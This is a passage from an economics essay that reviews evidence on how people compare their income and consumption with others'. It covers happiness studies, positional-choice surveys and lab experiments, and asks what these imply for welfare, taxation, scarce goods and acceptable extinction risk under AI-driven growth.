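### Comparison has the stronger support

The studies give stronger evidence that comparison limits life satisfaction than that adaptation does. The Californian experiment used random assignment, and the Norwegian study found an effect in a whole country. The positive effect of near neighbours' incomes in American ZIP codes is evidence against comparison, as is the Dutch lottery result, though the Dutch result is too imprecise to count for much. The most reliable test of adaptation found that life satisfaction did not adapt to wealth even after many years. The evidence is less clear for day-to-day feelings. Wealth affected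 the Swedish winners' happiness and mental health less than their life satisfaction, and Luttmer found no clear effect of neighbours' earnings on depression.

The size of the comparison effect is much less certain than its existence, and researchers know little about how long it lasts. In Luttmer's data, people who had lived in an area for less than seven years reacted somewhat more strongly to their neighbours' earnings than longer-term residents did, but the difference was not significant. If people eventually got used to having richer neighbours, comparison would matter less over a lifetime than these studies suggest.

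The distinction between comparison and adaptation affects how much extinction risk a planner should accept. Comparison lowers the acceptable risk, and so would adaptation that people fail to foresee, but adaptation they foresee does not. The results for Swedish lottery winners give little reason to think that life satisfaction adapts much.

The distinction between comparison and adaptation also affects what governments could do. If Luttmer's estimates are right, comparison means that a person's raise reduces their neighbours' combined happiness by about as much as it increases their own. A tax on consumption would then do less economic damage than usual, because it would discourage spending that harms others. Adaptation harms nobody else, so a tax would have no such harm to correct, though a government might help people foresee that they will adapt.

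Governments could also influence what people know about each other's incomes. Card and colleagues report that about a third of American companies forbid their staff to discuss pay. Their results suggest a reason, which is that disclosure upsets low-paid workers without pleasing the rest. But secrecy also stops underpaid people from finding out that they could earn more elsewhere.

None of these policies would make a shared 50-fold rise in income worth as much to each person as a rise that they alone received, because a tax can reduce the effort people waste on getting ahead but can't raise everybody's relative position. Policy could help more by changing how the gains are distributed, since the Californian results and the model by Allmis and colleagues both suggest that people at the bottom suffer most from comparison.

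### From small raises to a 50-fold rise

The income differences in these studies are much smaller than those of an AI boom. In Luttmer's sample, the standard deviation of log local earnings is about 0.26, so an area two standard deviations above the average earns less than three times as much as one two standard deviations below. A 10-fold rise in earnings is about 9 standard deviations, and a 50-fold rise is about 15.

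Luttmer's estimates leave the effect of such a rise very uncertain. If they held at any income, a 50-fold rise for one household would raise its happiness by 1.4 points, from the sample average of 5.55 almost to 7, the top of the scale. The same rise for everyone would add only 0.3 points. Allowing for statistical error, and assuming that the errors in the two estimates are independent, the shared rise could do anything from lowering happiness by 0.6 points to raising it by 1.3. A 10-fold rise for everyone would add about 0.2 points, with proportionally similar uncertainty.

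The comparison weight may also rise as people get richer, as it does in Turri's alternative. Luttmer found no sign that the effect of neighbours' earnings varied with a household's own income or with the level of those earnings. But the effect was barely detectable among people followed over time, so his tests would probably miss a gradual change in its strength.

Lottery wins are the largest sudden gains that researchers have studied, but few come close to the gains of an AI boom. At a 4% return, a prize of $1 million pays $40,000 a year, enough to double the average American's consumption. Raising consumption 10-fold would take a prize of about $9 million, and raising it 50-fold would take about $49 million. Winners also buy things that already exist, in a society that has not changed. AI growth might bring new medicines and other goods that no prize can buy today, and lottery studies can't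 measure how much people would value them or how quickly they would get used to them.

Studies of small income changes are a better guide to whether a society should start using AI than to how long it should continue. In Jones's simple model, the decision to start depends only on whether the first year's growth of 10% is worth that year's risk. The people in these studies have experienced income changes of about that size, so the estimates need no extrapolation. The decision to continue for 40 years depends on how people would feel at incomes that nobody has studied.

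## Survey choices and spending: which goods people compare

Researchers ask people whether they would rather earn $50,000 a year where others earn $25,000, or $100,000 where others earn $200,000. Prices are the same in both cases, so anyone who chooses $50,000 gives up half of their possible consumption to earn more than others. Answers to similar questions about houses, holidays, looks and safety suggest which goods people compare most. Data on income and happiness can't easily show this, because a raise can increase spending on many goods at once.

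Each answer also bounds a person's comparison weight, ζ. In the standard form, people value c/C^ζ, so the first world is worth 50/25^ζ and the second is worth 100/200^ζ. These are equal when 8^ζ = 2, or ζ = 1/3. Choosing the $50,000 world therefore implies a weight above 1/3, and choosing the $100,000 world implies a weight below it. Curvature doesn't affect the choice, because it changes how much better one world is but not which one is better.

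### Choosing between two worlds

In 1998, the American researchers Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published answers to such questions from students, faculty and staff. *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2001) reports that 48% of respondents chose the world where they had a lower income but a higher relative position. They cared most about being ahead in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about being ahead in holidays. Only 20% preferred one week of holiday when others had none over two weeks when others had four.

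Robin Hanson had complained that Frank offered no evidence on which activities cause the most status-seeking, but he searched further and found four studies the same day. *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 2005), a later survey extracted in Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, found that health and safety were among the things people compared least. People were also less concerned to be ahead on bad things, such as unpleasant dental work, than on good things, such as restaurant meals. More surprisingly, they compared public goods, such as neighbourhood playgrounds, more than private ones.

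Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, repeated the method in France and got mostly similar results. In Germany, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, put six questions to 1,552 adults, who could also say that they had no preference. The income question offered a choice between €3,000 a month when others had €2,000 and €4,000 when others had €6,000. 33% chose to be ahead, a choice that implies a ζ above 0.26. The share was slightly lower for their own child's IQ, followed by the child's school grades and housing wealth. 25% chose to be ahead in leisure, and 16% in having less debt than others.

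IQ was the only item for which more Germans chose to be ahead of others than to have more in absolute terms. Parents may choose this without envy, because a child who is cleverer than most has an advantage in the competition for jobs that Hirsch described. The survey can't separate this reason from the pleasure of being ahead.

### Imagined grandchildren

One question can show only whether the weight a person puts on relative income is above or below a certain value. Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002) narrowed the range by asking Swedish students a series of questions. The students chose the society in which an imagined grandchild would be most content, a framing meant to free them from their own circumstances. In one choice, the grandchild would earn either $2,500 a month where the average was $3,000, or $2,300 where the average was $2,000. Choosing the lower income implies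 a weight (ζ) above about 0.21. Most students cared about relative income, but in most cases absolute income mattered too.

Alpizar and his co-authors used the same method with 325 students at the University of Costa Rica. In one society, the grandchild earned 300,000 colones a month, about $1,000, and the average was 360,000. In the other, the average was 240,000, and the grandchild's income ranged from 300,000 down to 200,000 across seven questions. A student who accepted 285,000 but refused 270,000 would give up 5% of the grandchild's income to be above the average, but not 10%. That student's ζ is between 0.125 and 0.25.

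They then asked about particular goods. Grandchildren could normally decide how much to spend on a car, so the students imagined that the grandchild's employer provided it. One choice was between a car worth 4.5 million colones in a society where the average car was worth 5.4 million, and a car worth 3.7 million where the average was 3.6 million. The table gives the average weights, calculated with the same formula as the standard form. The last column leaves out students who chose the same society in every question about goods.

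| Good | Average comparison weight ζ | Share of students with ζ below 0.25 | Average without students who never varied their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.56 | 33% | 0.63 |
| Cars | 0.55 | 32% | 0.60 |
| Income | 0.45 | 48% | not calculated |
| Insurance | 0.41 | 51% | 0.38 |
| Holidays | 0.41 | 51% | 0.38 |

Visible goods rank highest, as expected, but the differences between goods are smaller than many economists had assumed. Alpizar and colleagues suggest that the method may have made insurance and holidays look more positional than they are. Respondents learn from the questionnaire what insurance everyone else has, but in ordinary life few people know how well their neighbours are insured.

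### What else the answers could mean

The average weight of 0.45 on income describes few of the students. Nearly half had a weight below 0.25, and 31% chose the poorer society in all seven questions. Those 31% are hard to explain because, in the seventh question, they preferred that a grandchild earn 200,000 colones where the average was 240,000 rather than 300,000 where the average was 360,000. Both incomes are a sixth below the average, so someone who cared only about the ratio c/C would be indifferent, and anyone who also cared about consumption itself should choose the higher income.

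These students may have been following a simple rule, such as always choosing the society with the lower average. Alpizar and colleagues suggest that such rules save effort, and that some people may like to see themselves as caring about status, or as not caring. The students may also have noticed that the gap in colones was smaller, 40,000 instead of 60,000. Their answers contribute about 70% of the average weight, and the average among the other students is only about 0.19. In Jones's simple model, a planner who used a weight of 0.45 would never switch the AI on, while one who used 0.19 would run it for about 26 years.

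Some people choose the poorer society because they dislike inequality. In the question about $50,000 and $100,000, the gap between the person's income and everyone else's is $25,000 in one world and $100,000 in the other. Someone who wanted equal incomes would choose the $50,000 world, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that they wanted to be ahead. This matters for AI because someone who dislikes inequality would lose nothing if growth made everyone equally rich.

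Mageli, Mannberg and Heen (2021), in *With whom, and about what, do we compare?*, designed a better question for testing whether people want others to have less. People could choose to earn $6,300 a month where others earned $7,900, $5,100 where others earned $4,300, or $5,100 where others earned the same. Anyone who prefers the second option to the third gains no income by it, so they must want others to have less.

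Mageli and colleagues found that significantly more people chose to be ahead when the comparison was with an anonymous person in society than when it was with friends or coworkers, the opposite of what the researchers expected. This result counts against Frank and Sunstein's correction for workplace safety, which assumes that people who work closely together care most about rank. It also suggests that growth across a whole country would lead people to compare themselves with others even if their friends did not get richer.

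Misunderstanding may also inflate the figures. The questions state that prices are the same in both worlds, but some people don't accept this. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, one reader argued that the supply of goods is fixed, so $50,000 among people with $25,000 buys more than $100,000 among people with $200,000. Someone who thinks this way would choose the smaller income to consume more.

The design with grandchildren probably biases the estimates upward in two further ways. Solnick and Hemenway found in 1998 that people choose to be ahead more often for their child than for themselves, and that students do so more often than faculty or staff. The German survey asked adults of all ages about their own income, and fewer of them chose to be ahead. Only 33% had a weight above 0.26, while 52% of the Costa Rican students had a weight above 0.25. Part of this difference may arise because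 only the Germans could state no preference.

There is also good evidence that the answers partly measure comparison. Behringer and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with three statements, such as that they often compare their popularity with other people's. Those who compared themselves more often were more likely to choose to be ahead on every item except debt, and the link was strongest for income and a child's IQ. The link hardly changed after controlling for people's satisfaction with their income, belief in hard work, and views on growth and the environment. However, someone who dislikes admitting to envy might both deny comparing themselves and avoid the answer that looks envious, which could partly explain why the two measures agree.

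### Whether richer people compare more

In Turri's alternative model, the comparison weight rises with income. A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias gives answers to two versions of the income question, apparently from the 2005 survey. When the choice was between $50,000 and $100,000, 33% chose to be ahead. When every figure was four times as large ($200,000 or $400,000), 48% did.

Under the standard form, the dividing line is ζ = 1/3 in both versions, so the same share of people should choose to be ahead in each. Under Turri's alternative, with an elasticity η of 0.5 and today's average at $50,000, the dividing line is 0.25 in the lower-income version and 0.08 in the higher-income one. More people should then choose to be ahead when incomes are higher, as they did. The result also fits the simpler idea that people worry about status once they have enough to live on comfortably.

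Other surveys have mixed results on whether richer people compare more. In Germany, people more satisfied with their household income were somewhat more likely to choose to be ahead in income, although the link was significant only after the researchers controlled for several other attitudes. In Costa Rica, students with richer parents cared less about relative income. Alpizar and colleagues suggest that rich people may compare themselves with other rich people, and so care little about the average. Solnick and Hemenway found in 2005 that income made no significant difference. These differences between people within one country may not show how the same people would change if they all became richer.

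Johansson-Stenman and Sterner (2013), in *Discounting and Relative Consumption*, judge that the evidence is inconclusive but points towards a weight on relative consumption that rises with income. If so, individuals overvalue future consumption from society's point of view, because a growing part of it will only cancel out other people's gains. If the weight rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while incomes quadruple, then by their formula the value of a future dollar relative to one today is only five sevenths as large for a planner as for an individual. If incomes grow by 10% a year, quadrupling takes about 14 years, and the difference is equivalent to adding 2.4 percentage points to the annual discount rate.

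### What people do with real money

People may answer hypothetical questions in ways they would not act on, because their answers have no consequences. Freer, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab*, tested comparison with real money. They put 224 participants at the University of Essex into groups of four for 15 rounds. In each round, participants had a minute to drag sliders on a screen to the halfway mark, and earned a token worth 50 pence for each one. They could keep their tokens or spend them on decals, digital pictures of the laboratory's logo that vanished at the end of the round. A decal's only use was to appear on a screen that compared the four members' purchases.

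The share of participants who bought decals fell from 35% in the first round to 27% in the tenth. The rules then changed to let each person revise their purchase after seeing what the others had bought. The share of buyers jumped to 73%, even before anyone had revised a purchase, and spending almost doubled. Freer and his co-authors did not expect such a strong effect and suspect that part of it came from restarting the game.

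In the last five rounds, people who bought decals spent about one token more for each extra token that the others in their group spent on average. If one member permanently spent an extra token and the other three responded in this way, all four would spend one more token and their relative positions would not change. But most buyers did not revise their purchases, so the link may partly reflect habits that each group had formed over many rounds.

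Half of the sessions showed people's chosen usernames next to their purchases, and the other half kept purchases anonymous. Spending was about one token per round higher with usernames, which was not a statistically significant difference, but usernames slowed the decline in spending over the first ten rounds. People therefore spent money to compare themselves with others even when nobody could tell who had bought what.

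The results also bear on models in which people care about rank, such as Robson's. Someone who wanted to overtake a particular person as cheaply as possible would buy one more decal than that person, but only about a third of the buyers did so, and the chance to revise did not raise that share. Freer and colleagues found that the best explanation was a model in which people compare themselves with each member of the group separately, mind being behind more than they enjoy being ahead, and care less about each person the further away that person is. A University of Vermont article summarizes a later American survey by Solnick as "Just ahead of the Joneses", which fits this pattern. If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, an AI boom that enriched a few distant billionaires might trouble most people less than one that enriched their acquaintances.

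The stakes were very small. The computer paid out one round in 15, chosen at random, so a token cost its owner about 3 pence on average. In the last five rounds, people gave up about 15 to 19 pence a round to buy decals. They also had nothing else to spend tokens on, and some may have bought decals out of boredom.

Freer and colleagues also cite studies of more ordinary spending. In one field experiment, people wanted platinum credit cards even when the cards had no extra practical benefit, and they used them mostly where others could see. Black and Hispanic households in the United States spend more on visible goods than similar White households do, perhaps so that strangers don't underestimate their incomes. The neighbors of Dutch lottery winners, who spent more on cars, fit this pattern.

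Spending of this kind shows that people respond to being seen, but it does not measure how much of a good's value disappears when everybody has more of it. Alpizar and colleagues explain that the two can differ because a good can have a high comparison weight either by bringing a lot of status or by having little direct use. Someone with a high weight on fashionable clothes may buy more of them, while someone with a high weight on heavy trucks may buy fewer because trucks are of little use to them. In the extreme case of decals, which have no direct use, the weight is 1.

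### Free time and safety

The surveys mostly agree that people compare free time less than income, but disagree about how much less. In a random sample of Swedes, Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007) found in *Do You Enjoy Having More than Others?* that income and cars were highly positional, that leisure and car safety were much less so, and that people might not compare leisure at all. In Costa Rica, by contrast, the weight on holidays was 0.41, almost as high as on income. Luttmer's finding that people with richer neighbours were less satisfied with their leisure time also counts against the Swedish result.

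The German results suggest that even the one-quarter share who chose to be ahead in leisure may overstate how much people compare their leisure with others'. People who believed in hard work were more likely to choose that option, which had longer working hours, perhaps because they wanted to work more whatever others did. Once the researchers controlled for such attitudes, people's tendency to compare themselves with others no longer predicted their answers about leisure.

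This disagreement makes a large difference to policy. Alpizar and colleagues calculate that, if holidays are untaxed, a 31% tax on cars would correct for the harm that buyers do to others. The tax is fairly low because people who buy smaller cars may work less, and their extra holidays also make others feel worse off. If nobody compared holidays, the same formula would give a tax of 122%. The disagreement also affects whether free time would be a better use of new wealth from AI than more consumption. If people don't compare free time, an extra month of holiday is worth as much to each person when everyone gets it as when only that person does.

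There is less evidence on safety. In the 2005 American survey, health and safety were among the goods people compared least, and the Swedish survey found the same for car safety. An earlier version of the Swedish study, by Martinsson, Johansson-Stenman and Carlsson (2003), suggested that people might not compare car safety at all, but the published abstract suggests this only about leisure. Safety may rank low partly because of how the questions were worded, since people compare bad things less than good ones and danger is a bad thing. This wording effect hardly matters for the choice about extinction, because death is a bad thing too.

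The main contrary result is for insurance in Costa Rica, but insurance is a poor proxy for safety. The students chose between policies with different money values, so they may have compared the money. A closer question would ask people whether they would rather live to 80 where others live to 70, or to 90 where others live to 100. Under the standard form, people would choose to live to 90 if the weight they put on comparison was below about a third, the same threshold as before. If most people chose to live to 90, comparison would reduce the value of staying alive only a little.

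A planner should accept less extinction risk if people compare survival less than consumption. For a sudden 50-fold rise in everyone's consumption, with logarithmic utility, the highest acceptable risk was 39%, assuming people compare nothing. A new calculation puts a weight of 0.45, the Costa Rican average, on comparisons of consumption. The limit then falls to 26% if people don't compare survival at all, but only to 38% if they compare it as much as the Costa Rican students compared insurance.

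People in the 2005 survey compared their neighbourhood's playgrounds with those of other neighbourhoods, and a town can get ahead of the next one by building a better playground. Public safety is different because an AI that is safe for one country is usually safe for all of them. A country that pays to prevent extinction also protects the others, so it gains no advantage over them.

### What people would buy with the money from AI

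Alpizar and colleagues prove that the comparison weight on income is an average of the weights on individual goods, each counted by its share of the extra dollar a person spends. The weight that matters for AI growth therefore depends on what people would buy with the new money. The Costa Rican figures, excluding students who never varied their answers, give a weight of 0.56 if three quarters of each extra dollar goes on houses and cars and the rest on holidays and insurance, and 0.44 if the shares are reversed. If people did not compare holidays and insurance at all, these weights would be 0.46 and 0.15.

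Medical spending could fall at either end of this range. Treatment that adds years to life seems to be among the things people compare least, but cosmetic surgery changes looks, which people compare more than almost anything else. Solnick told Harvard Magazine that if looks are a positional good, people who have surgery raise the standard for everyone else. If AI made everybody more attractive, people might therefore be no happier with their appearance, whereas an AI-developed cure for cancer would keep most of its value however many people it cured.

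## What would remain scarce in an economy of AI abundance

If AI made most goods cheap, people would spend more of their income on the rest. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the University of Chicago economist Alex Imas expects much of that money to go to what he calls the relational sector, where the person who provides the service or makes the object is part of what the customer pays for. It includes teaching, nursing, live performance and handmade goods.

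The argument draws on the history of farming. About 40% of American workers were farmers in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now. People still eat plenty, but food takes a much smaller share of their incomes. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes explain more than three quarters of such shifts between industries, with changes in relative prices explaining the rest. The spending of rich households hints at what may come next. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio is higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

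### Paying for what others can't have

Imas thinks richer people will want human-made things partly because other people can't have them. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested this motive in four experiments. In the first, 118 people could buy a T-shirt designed for the study. In some sessions, a public roll of a die barred a few people from buying. There were enough shirts for everyone, so this did not make them scarcer for the rest. The median price people would pay was $5 in those sessions and $2.50 in the others, and the average was nearly 50% higher in the sessions where some people were barred.

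The third experiment, run online with 446 people, suggests why. Participants offered more for an art print when more of the other people in their group might be barred from buying it. This effect disappeared when the researchers told them that the others wanted the print no more than they did, apparently because barring people who don't care much about an object adds nothing to its value.

In the fourth experiment, 100 people stated what they would pay for the print if everyone could buy it, and what they would pay if 40 of them, chosen at random, could not. The median rose 50%, from $4 to $6, though Imas describes this in the essay as nearly a doubling. Of the participants, 53% offered more when others were barred, while 22% offered less. By these medians, people would pay a third less for the print when everyone can buy it than when some people cannot.

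Imas and Madarász explain the results with a formula in which an owner values an object at their own liking for it plus a fraction α of how much more the keenest excluded person wants it. They estimate α at about 0.9 from the T-shirt data, though they warn against relying on that figure. Suppose an owner's liking for a print is worth $4 and an excluded person would value it at $7. The owner then values it at 4 + 0.9 × 3 = $6.70. If AI gave the excluded person a free copy, that person would gain $7 and the owner would lose $2.70.

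But if ten owners had each enjoyed excluding the same person, they would together lose $27 when that person got a copy. A planner who counted their pleasure would keep that person from having something that costs nothing to copy. Few people would accept this, which is a reason to leave such pleasures out when judging what abundance is worth.

Imas's essay also describes newer work with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-made one, apparently because people assume that anyone could reproduce AI work at any time. Without its exclusivity, a unique human-made print would therefore lose about 31% of its value, compared with 17% for an AI-made one. Imas does not give the number of bidders, and art is probably an extreme case. If the difference holds for other goods, AI-made goods would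 lose a smaller share of their value than handmade ones when everyone has them.

People also prefer human work for reasons unrelated to exclusivity. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people liked the same paintings less when they were labeled as AI-made, even if they could not tell AI paintings from human ones. The usual explanations are that people value an artist's effort and feel a connection to the maker. In experiments that Columbia Business School describes, work credited to both a human and an AI fell in between. The distinction matters for the comparison weight because a patient who values a nurse's company loses nothing when other patients have nurses too.

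### Whether human time would dominate spending

Status could also push spending towards human time. Suppose every household had a machine that could make any object for free. Expensive trainers would no longer impress anyone, because everybody could make a pair. A suit that took a tailor forty hours would still show that its owner could get forty hours of someone's time. People would want such things and would have to work for one another to get them, so jobs and money could survive even if nobody needed them. But each person has only 24 hours a day, and the average person could not receive more hours of service than they gave, however rich the society became.

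*Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), by the economist Philip Trammell for the research organisation Forethought, shows how strongly spending could shift toward human services even if people don't care about status. In one example, utility is 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide at most 10 units of utility and human services at most 1. If L stays at 1 while K grows, people spend 9% of their income on human services when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. By then they have so many machine-made goods that they value a concert ticket more than a large amount of extra food.

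Even at that point, human services provide only about 6% of their utility. Spending can therefore be a poor guide to what makes people's lives good. If people one day spent nearly everything on status and human attention, that alone would not show that cheap goods had benefited them little.

Trammell doubts that human services will come to dominate spending, partly because they take time to enjoy. Going to a concert means giving up an evening of machine-made entertainment, and if that becomes good enough, people might not go even if the ticket were free. Companies also keep inventing substitutes for anything scarce. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, although the company controlled how much of it was made. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell adds that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages but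 still spend almost nothing on human performers.

Imas replies that the relational sector is much broader than the arts. Care, education, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. This is a fair point about the next few decades, but much of that employment exists because machines can't yet do the work, so the employment figure doesn't measure how many people would choose a human nurse over an equally good robot.

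Trammell also points to what he calls contest goods, such as weapons, legal services and advertising, whose value depends on having more than a rival. If AI made legal work ten times cheaper, both sides in a lawsuit could buy ten times as much, and the verdict might be the same. In Trammell's central case, these goods keep their share of spending however cheap they become. Contest goods have a comparison weight close to 1. If 30% of each extra dollar went to them and the rest to goods with a weight of 0.2, the average weight would be about 0.44.

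The very rich may compete over wealth itself. People already accept lower returns to own sports teams, newspapers and rocket companies, and Trammell suggests that two people competing to own the most capital could eventually account for almost all income. Such competition would create little demand for workers such as tailors or musicians.

### Land and other fixed goods

Imas accepts that land, energy and computing power may also absorb much income. Hirsch's suburban land is the classic case. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows that whether its price soars when everything else becomes cheap depends on how much more people buy when prices fall.

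People in Song's model divide their spending between a machine-made good that AI keeps making cheaper, a good in fixed supply such as land, and ordinary resources, which are also the raw material for the machine-made good. If people care equally about land and ordinary resources, the total rent on land equals the economy's stock of resources minus the amount that goes into the machine-made good. Suppose that the stock is 100 and the machine-made good uses 40, so land earns 60. AI then cuts the price of the machine-made good by 90%:

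- If people buy three times as much of it, it uses only 12, and the rent on land rises to 88.
- If they buy ten times as much, it still uses 40, and the rent stays at 60.
- If they buy fifteen times as much, it uses 60, and the rent falls to 40.

Song therefore calls abundance an "expenditure condition". A good is abundant when satisfying everyone's demand for it takes almost none of the economy's resources, which a low price does not guarantee. The effect on rents depends on the curvature of utility, which also largely determined how much risk the planner accepted in Jones's models. Rents rise if the curvature for the machine-made good is above 1, stay the same if it is 1 and fall if it is below 1. When people quickly have enough of what AI makes, more of it benefits them little, and the money they save drives up rents.

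A rise in rent transfers money from tenants to landowners without changing the amount of land. In Song's model, the share of land each person gets to use falls between their share of purchasing power and their share of land ownership. If people care equally about land and ordinary resources, it is the average of the two. Someone with 1% of purchasing power and no land would then get to use 0.5% of the land, however cheap AI made everything else. Dividing land ownership equally usually makes access to land more equal, but it can make access less equal if the people with the most land have the least money, as with retired farmers.

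Unlike land, a fixed stock of computer chips can earn less and less if better AI gets more output from each chip. It keeps earning rent only if people want more output than the chips can produce.

Song's numbers come from simulations, not from data, and the model leaves out people's comparisons with others. Song notes that concern for relative position could keep people competing after they had enough of the goods. It could also cause losses that the model does not count, which would strengthen the case for corrective policy. For example, households might pay extra for a good address because of how it ranks, on top of what they pay for the land.

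### If a few people get most of the gains

Who owns the scarce goods affects wellbeing more when people compare themselves with others. Turri measures the cost of inequality as the share of its consumption a society could give up, in return for perfect equality, without lowering average utility. As a society gets richer, this share stays constant in the standard form but rises towards 100% in Turri's alternative, where comparison matters more as consumption grows.

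The table applies Turri's formulas to a society in which half the people consume 50% of the average and the other half consume 150%. It uses logarithmic utility, a comparison weight ζ of 0.2 at today's consumption and, for the alternative, an elasticity η of 0.5.

| Average consumption (today = 1) | No comparison | Standard form | Turri's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 16% | 16% |
| 10 | 13% | 16% | 35% |
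| 50 | 13% | 16% | 68% |

In the last row of Turri's alternative, an equal society 16 times as rich as today's would be as well off as this unequal one at 50 times. The inequality lowers utility by 0.14 units per person at every level of wealth. The percentage rises because extra consumption becomes worth so little that people would give up most of it to avoid that loss. Turri's result therefore reflects the shrinking value of growth as much as inequality.

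AI could also make incomes more unequal. Suppose that everyone consumes 1 today and that AI multiplies average consumption by ten at once. With logarithmic utility and a value of 6 for a year of life, a new calculation gives the highest extinction risk that the planner would accept:

| Who gets the gain | No comparison | ζ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 28% | 23% |
| One tenth of the population | 7% | 0% |

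In the second row, a tenth of the population ends up consuming 91 and the other 90% still consume 1. At ζ = 0.2, that 90% lose as much as they would from a 37% cut in their own consumption, and their losses slightly outweigh the top tenth's gains.

This assumes people compare themselves with the national average. If the winners compared themselves only with other winners, and the rest only with one another, the limit at ζ = 0.2 would be about 6%. In a laboratory study by Freer and colleagues, people cared less about those further away from them, which suggests the truth is somewhere in between. Either way, in this example the distribution of the gains matters much more than a modest concern with other people's consumption.

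Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, draws a similar conclusion from happiness data. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Because happiness rises with the logarithm of income, growth that mostly benefits the rich raises average happiness only a little. There is a precedent in the Industrial Revolution. Between 1760 and 1840, output per person in Britain grew while real wages barely rose, so someone could spend a whole working life without benefiting from the new machines.

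### Purpose and standing without work

If AI took people's jobs, they might lose more than income. Gallup asked people in 132 countries whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning. People in poor countries were more likely to say yes, although people in rich ones were more satisfied with their lives. Greater religiosity in poor countries seems to account for the difference in meaning. In Japanese data, people's sense of *ikigai*, or what makes life worth living, rises only weakly with income and is more closely linked to volunteering and community life. Stevenson concludes that higher incomes from AI would not by themselves protect people's sense of purpose.

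Technology can also raise the standards by which people judge themselves. When washing machines and vacuum cleaners reached American homes, families began to expect cleaner houses and fancier cooking. Mothers in 1965 still did 32 hours of housework a week, more than both parents combined do now. Stevenson expects AI to have a similar effect on office work at first, with everyone asked for more and better output.

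In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, the economist Ioana Marinescu notes that losing a job raises a person's risk of death, which suggests that work provides more than pay. She thinks governments could replace the income more easily than the happiness and meaning. But the people studied lost their jobs while most others kept theirs. If nearly everyone stopped working, being out of work would no longer mark anyone as a failure, so that part of the harm might shrink. People would still miss the daily routine, the company and the feeling of being useful.

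People could also gain status outside the economy. Stevenson lists parents, neighbours, coaches, volunteers and artists among the roles that could give people pride if society honoured them more. The total amount of status can grow if people can choose which comparisons to care about. Five friends with different hobbies, for example, can each be the best in the group at one. People may still gain status this way when machines outperform everyone, since they still spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers.

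This reply is partly right, but people can't simply choose to ignore money. In the survey by Mageli and colleagues, more people wanted to be ahead of an anonymous member of society than wanted to be ahead of their friends. Hobbies and friendships also make life worth more whether or not AI growth happens, so they give the planner more to lose from extinction. They strengthen the case for AI only if AI gives people more time for them.

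New goods are a stronger reason to expect large gains. Trammell imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, who might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend all their extra income on singers. Instead, people invented goods such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. If AI keeps inventing goods like these, utility may level off later than it would with today's goods. People would probably compare some of their new goods with other people's, as they now do with cars.

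Better health could also raise welfare, since people compare health less than most goods. Trammell lists extra years of life among the things that some people may never have enough of. But longer lives would make land and other fixed goods scarcer, because more people would be alive at once to share them.

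## How strong the concern is, and how much it changes the acceptable risk

Estimates of the comparison weight ζ run from about 0.1 to 1, almost the whole range it can take. They differ partly because researchers use different methods, deriving ζ from happiness surveys, hypothetical choices or stock returns.

### Turning each kind of study into a weight

Happiness researchers usually relate a person's happiness to the logarithms of their own income and other people's. In their review of this work, Clark, Frijters and Shields (2008), in *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility*, write the relation as

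happiness = b₁ ln y + b₂ ln(y/y*)

where y is the person's income and y* is the average income of the people they compare themselves with. When y rises alone, happiness rises in proportion to b₁ + b₂. When y* rises alone, it falls in proportion to b₂. The comparison weight is the second effect divided by the first, b₂/(b₁ + b₂). In Luttmer's American data, doubling a household's income added 0.25 points and doubling its neighbours' took away 0.19, so ζ is 0.76.

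Some of the studies that Clark and colleagues review give higher values. British workers' job satisfaction fell as similar workers' pay rose, by as much as it increased with their own pay, so ζ was 1. Canadians' life satisfaction responded in the same way to average income in their neighbourhood. In a survey of 9,200 Chinese households, relative income mattered at least twice as much as income itself, so ζ was at least two thirds.

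Akay and Martinsson measured what Swedish adults would give up to be ahead, using questions similar to those put to the Costa Rican students. They calculated ζ from the gap between incomes instead of the ratio, which gives almost the same weights. On income, 76% chose to be ahead when that choice implied a weight above 0.25, 53% when it implied one above 0.50 and 48% when it implied one above 0.74. Akay and Martinsson place each group in the middle of its range, which gives an average of about 0.56. Three quarters of that average comes from the 48%, whose weights could be anywhere between 0.74 and 1. If everyone were at the bottom of their range, the average would be 0.44.

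Stock returns give an indirect estimate of ζ. The extra return investors demand for holding shares depends on γ, the curvature of utility when other people's consumption stays the same. In Abel's model, the interest rate on safe assets depends on a different curvature, γ̃ = ζ + (1−ζ)γ, because it reflects how much people value next year's consumption when everybody expects to be richer. Apart from a smaller term for uncertainty, this rate is the discount rate plus growth times γ̃. Turri uses the same γ̃ in the folk theorem.

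Suppose γ must be 6 to explain the return on shares, consumption grows at 2% a year and people discount the future at 1% a year. If people did not compare their consumption with others' (ζ = 0), safe assets would pay 13%, far more than they have historically. If ζ is 0.8, γ̃ is 2 and safe assets would pay 5%. An economist who chooses ζ to match the interest rate will therefore tend to get a high value. But habits based on people's own past consumption also lower the predicted interest rate, so matching the rate this way is weak evidence that people compare themselves with others.

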